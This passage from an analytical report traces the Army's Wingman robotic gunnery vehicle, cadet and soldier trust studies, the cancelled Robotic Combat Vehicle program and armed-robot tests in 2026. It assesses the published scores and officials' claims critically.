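The two crews also talked differently. In AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems*, Anthony Baker of ARL describes transcribing the conversations of a soldier crew and a marine crew at Fort Benning, almost certainly the same two. Talk between commander and gunner made up almost half of the soldiers' conversation but only about 35 percent of the marines', which was spread more evenly. Baker thought the marines were still working out an unfamiliar task and sharing what they saw. That fits the scores, but with only one crew of each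 kind, we can't separate the effect of talking differently from the effect of knowing gunnery better.

### Would a manned crew have done better?

Wingman probably passed, but the trial doesn't show by how much. Neither crew fought the same seven engagements in an ordinary gun vehicle, so it is unclear how many points they lost because of the robot and how many because the course was hard or they were performing worse than usual that week. Schaefer and colleagues also did not compare Wingman's scores with any of the Army's existing scores from manned crews.

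The soldiers' dry runs are a partial substitute. From Wednesday on they scored between 672 and 683 and qualified on every engagement, so they could find targets through the robot's camera, give the right commands and finish in time. The points they lost in live fire must have come mostly from missing targets and from problems with the gun itself. A manned crew would presumably lose some points between dry and live fire too, but not to a dropped radio link, and someone could reach the gun when it stopped.

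### After October 2018

The engineers expected ARES to be working on the vehicle for the next event, which could have shown whether automatic aiming raised the live scores. No public report gives the results of such a run or of the military utility assessment planned for 2019 or 2020.

ARL did publish a simulator study from that period. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, had 28 West Point cadets work in pairs as the robot's driver and gunner, with a retired Army master gunner playing the commander. Each pair fought five engagements with targets exposed for 100 seconds and five with the standard 50. The researchers wanted better ways to measure trust in a team, so they recorded heart rates, facial expressions and speech as well as gunnery scores. Because the cadets were shooting on a virtual range, the Army could not use their scores to certify the real Humvee.

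## What did later Army robot vehicles take from Wingman?

Wingman's clearest contribution to later Army robot vehicles was a set of research methods, along with several of the researchers who developed them. Later robots also used RTK, Wingman's driving software, but they could have got it from other Army programs that had it. There is little evidence that the armed robots the Army tried in autumn 2026 took anything from Wingman.

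### What officials said would carry over

In 2018 TARDEC expected Wingman's lessons to "directly feed" a new program, Combat Vehicle Robotics (COVER), which would team soldiers with larger robots. For the planned move to M113 carriers, according to the U.S. Army news story, engineers wanted to add a .50 calibre machine gun and a different remote weapon station (CROWS) to help the gunner find targets on the move.

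An armed M113 robot had already appeared at the Northern Strike exercise in 2017, and soldiers operated others at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. That fits the plan, but it is weak evidence that these robots inherited anything from Wingman. The M113 is an old vehicle that the Army owns in large numbers, so any team that needed a tracked vehicle for experiments might have chosen it.

### Trust in the simulator

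The connection is easiest to trace in research. ARL's trust study with West Point cadets used Wingman's simulator, so the cadets worked with Wingman's own software and displays.

The researchers recruited 48 cadets but got complete results from only 24, or twelve pairs. The others dropped out because of technical problems, missed appointments or lack of time. Each pair had five minutes of instruction and an untimed practice run before the two scored exercises.

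The pairs averaged 61 points per engagement when targets stayed up for 100 seconds and 65 when they stayed up for the standard 50. Schaefer and colleagues had expected the extra time to help, but every pair did the longer exercise first, so the cadets had more practice by the time they reached the shorter one. They did get faster, taking an average of 49 seconds to hit a target in their first engagement and 21 in their last.

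The report generously describes these scores as within the range of qualification after only five minutes of training. In each exercise, only three of the twelve pairs averaged 70 points or more. The pairs also had an expert commander, Ralph Brewer of the research team, which is more help than most beginners get.

Cadets rated their readiness, confidence and trust on a seven-point scale, and most averages fell between 5.3 and 5.8. Trust in the automated weapon system was lower, at 4.4 among gunners and 4.6 among drivers. Pairs that hit targets sooner in the second exercise tended to trust the weapon system more. The researchers call this correlation significant, but their p-value of 0.060 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Gunners reported a heavier workload than drivers, as gunners in the October 2018 crews had.

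The body measurements were less useful. The wristband's software calculated heart rates incorrectly, so the researchers had to recalculate them from the raw signal. They then trained a classifier to tell from three seconds of wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version reached 63 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It used only one direction of movement at the gunner's wrist, so it may simply have detected a hand working the controller.

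The publicity went well beyond these results. The title of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's release, *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020), implies that the trust was mutual, but the researchers measured only what the cadets thought and did. According to the release, Robert Thomson, a West Point researcher, also said the study involved "an actual live-fire exercise", but all the shooting took place on a virtual range.

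### Fort Carson, 2020

The Soldier Operational Experiment at Fort Carson examined some of the same questions with soldiers and real vehicles. A platoon rode in modified Bradley fighting vehicles and controlled armed M113 robots from inside them. Four soldiers trained to operate the Bradleys' systems, and eight trained on the robots, forming four robot crews.

Each robot crew had a driver and a gunner, as in Wingman. The October 2018 crews had said the robot's driver often had too little to do, but the Army had not yet combined the two jobs.

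The robot crews fired live rounds in seven engagements, six defensive and one offensive. Evaluators scored them under the Army's ordinary crew gunnery rules, with the usual 70 points to qualify:

| Crew | 1 | 2 (offensive) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 689 |
| 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
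| 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |

Brewer and colleagues give crew 3's total as 684, but its seven scores add up to 689, and their average for all four crews is correct only if the total is 689. They attribute crew 7's low score to inexperience. The crew was slow to identify targets and then took too long to destroy them.

Three of the four crews beat 563, the best live score from Wingman's October 2018 trial, and two of them qualified on every engagement. This is the best public evidence that soldiers could pass a gunnery test using a robot. But the test was three engagements short of a full Table VI, and the paper does not report whether the robots fired on the move. The vehicles and range were different from Wingman's, so the scores don't measure how much the technology had improved in two years.

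Automation doesn't explain much of this either, because the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training, and were slow to adopt the new technology. Brewer and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the systems were at an early stage and completely new to the soldiers.

The soldiers also didn't much trust the robots. They rated them from 1 to 7 on four qualities, with 4 as the neutral point:

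| Quality | Robot drivers | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Drivers may have been harsher because they dealt directly with the driving software, which had technical problems and a speed limit in autonomous mode. The gunners also gave the robots' autonomy a low rating, although they never used it to drive. Brewer and colleagues think the drivers' opinions may have influenced the gunners' ratings. The drivers also gave the vehicles' camera systems an average trust rating of 26 out of 100, while the other crew members' averages ranged from 43 to 52.

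These ratings are much less positive than the cadets', though the numbers are not directly comparable because the two groups answered partly different questions. Still, a simulator may well be a poor guide to how far soldiers will trust a real armed vehicle, since a cadet who trusted the simulated robot too much risked only a bad score.

The soldiers operating the Bradleys' own systems had little to do with the robots during gunnery. Brewer and colleagues suggested giving these soldiers a bigger role, perhaps by letting them take over a robot's weapon or provide security.

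The research at Fort Carson clearly took its methods from Wingman. Five of the paper's nine authors had worked on the cadet study, and they describe their trust research as building on Wingman. They asked about the same four qualities of the robot as ARL had in earlier Wingman studies, and again combined questionnaires with scores and recordings of the crew talking. In four transcribed runs, the better crews used more words about seeing and hearing, but four runs are too few to make this a dependable measure of teamwork. For future experiments, the researchers planned to add a new tool, designed for gunnery with manned and unmanned vehicles, for reviewing a run with the crew.

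The software is harder to trace, because Brewer and colleagues do not name the program that drove the robots at Fort Carson or the crews' displays. Their paper therefore does not establish that either RTK or Wingman's WMI displays were used there. RTK is more likely, because the Army later built its plans for robotic combat vehicles around it.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

Those plans had begun with three sizes of robot. The January 2019 versions, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), were:

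| Version | Weight | Intended weapons | Could the Army afford to lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10 tons | Self-defence weapons, anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons | Yes, it was expendable |
| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | Enough to defeat light and medium armour | Preferably not, it was "durable" |
| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | A direct-fire weapon able to defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle | No, it should survive as well as a crewed vehicle |

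The Army wanted the robots to scout ahead of manned vehicles, guard their flanks and discourage ambushes. Udvare had made a similar case for Wingman. Operators in manned vehicles would control the robots at first, but the Army hoped that one person might later control several.

In January 2020 the Army chose QinetiQ to build four light prototypes and Textron to build four medium ones. In August 2023 the Army's acquisition chief said the Army would concentrate on the light version, and by March 2024 it had replaced the light, medium and heavy versions with a single vehicle on a common chassis.

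Textron, McQ, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense competed to build that vehicle. They shared $24.7 million for the first phase, and each had to deliver two prototypes by August 2024. In March 2025, Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* reported that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won, though the Army had not announced a winner. The Army planned to decide on production in fiscal 2027 and give the vehicles to a first unit the following year.

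In 2025, Army leaders still had not settled how much the first vehicles would do on their own or how many soldiers each would need. Wingman had used two operators for one robot in 2018, and the Army had not yet achieved the manpower savings it hoped for.

The program ended in May 2025, before the Army signed the expected contract. Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat vehicle programs, wrote in an internal email that "RCV will stop development." Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes an unnamed Army source who gave two reasons: the vehicles would cost almost $3 million each, and the Army did not want to depend on a single vendor when it could combine several companies' robots and software.

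The objection to a single vendor is a little odd, because the Army had designed the competition to end with one. Budget pressure probably mattered more. At about the time Textron learned it had won, Army leaders had identified RCV as a possible cut in an exercise to move 8 percent of spending to higher priorities.

Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told the Army secretary to "review this decision" to cancel the Robotic Combat Vehicle. She called the cancellation "terribly unfair and a real mistake" and cited the program as an example of the innovation the Pentagon needed, according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*.

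### What happened to the software

RTK is the strongest candidate for a Wingman technology that lasted. By the end, some companies were complaining that the Army was too "wedded" to RTK, which had run into trouble during development. According to the Congressional Research Service, even the Army's more optimistic leaders admitted that RTK was not yet good enough and that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited missions. They argued that the way to improve RTK was to put it in the field.

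Industry's alternative was not obviously ready either. After the Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024, one official said industry was "nowhere near where people think". Wingman could not have done much to solve this problem, because its wheels were chocked during its live-fire runs in October 2018.

When the Army cancelled the RCV vehicle, it had not decided what to do with the separate RCV software program, and Dean wrote only that the program's future was "unknown". The Army could keep RTK as government property without buying any Ripsaws, but it would not have to use RTK in the next robot.

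### A cheaper replacement

By August 2025 the Army had started again with Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicles (UGCRV), capped at $650,000 each, according to *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, a page by the defence conference company IDGA. The cap is less than a quarter of the price that helped end RCV, although the two figures may not cover the same equipment.

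One of Udvare's arguments for Wingman applies better to a cheap robot than to an expensive one, because a commander will be more willing to send a cheap robot forward and lose it. The price limit also favours vehicles that companies already make over an Army design descended from Wingman.

IDGA planned sessions on UGCRV for its June 2026 conference, so people in the industry still expected the effort to continue. The planned sessions do not show that the Army had chosen or bought a vehicle, and it is unclear how far UGCRV had progressed by late 2026.

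### Armed robots in autumn 2026

In the 2018 news story, Udvare predicted that autonomous systems would not be smart enough "for decades" to handle complex operations on their own, including the split-second judgements that people make in them. He also singled out "unstructured environments", which lack the roads and markings that make driving easier for a machine.

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes an exercise on 15 October 2026 in which four robotic vehicles crossed that kind of ground at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator used satellite imagery of a simulated threat to send them out. The lead vehicle drove partway up a hill, spotted a possible target by itself and stopped, and two others came forward to support it. The exercise ended with a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away.

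A human operator authorised fire, and could look at what the vehicles had found before deciding whether to launch an explosive drone at it. Jason Gregory of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said the robots handled movement and detection but would not fire until a human gave the order, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026).

The trial counts against Udvare's forecast about driving and finding targets, because the robots did both within eight years. It does not test whether they could manage a whole fight alone, since a person chose the mission and controlled the weapons. Udvare also predicted that one soldier might manage several vehicles by 2035, and the trial comes close to that. One operator supervised all four robots at Fort Knox, whereas Wingman needed two operators for one vehicle. But this was a proof of concept with a simulated attack,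 and one person might struggle to supervise four robots under real fire. DARPA planned another test for December to collect soldiers' opinions.

The Fort Knox vehicles came from RACER, a DARPA program for fast off-road driving. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents the program as fulfilling the promise of the agency's Grand Challenge, a robot race held two decades earlier. RACER's heavy vehicle uses the Textron M5, according to Janes, and the M5 was Textron's entry for the medium RCV. This shared chassis links RACER to RCV, but it does not connect RACER's software to Wingman's.

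At a live-fire demonstration in Grafenwoehr, Germany, on 12 November, the Army launched drones from an unmanned ground vehicle. The drones "struck a target autonomously", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). A second ground vehicle carried a Javelin anti-tank missile on a remote mount, and soldiers made a separate strike with a manually flown drone. The Army's Armaments Center ran the event. Its predecessor, ARDEC, supplied Wingman's weapon station, but the article does not mention any Wingman technology.

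The article also leaves out who authorised the drone launch and whether anyone could call off the attack afterwards. A soldier may have selected the target and left the drones to fly to it, which would make them semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the drones selected the target themselves, the Army had gone well beyond anything Wingman attempted, and beyond what Udvare expected for the foreseeable future.
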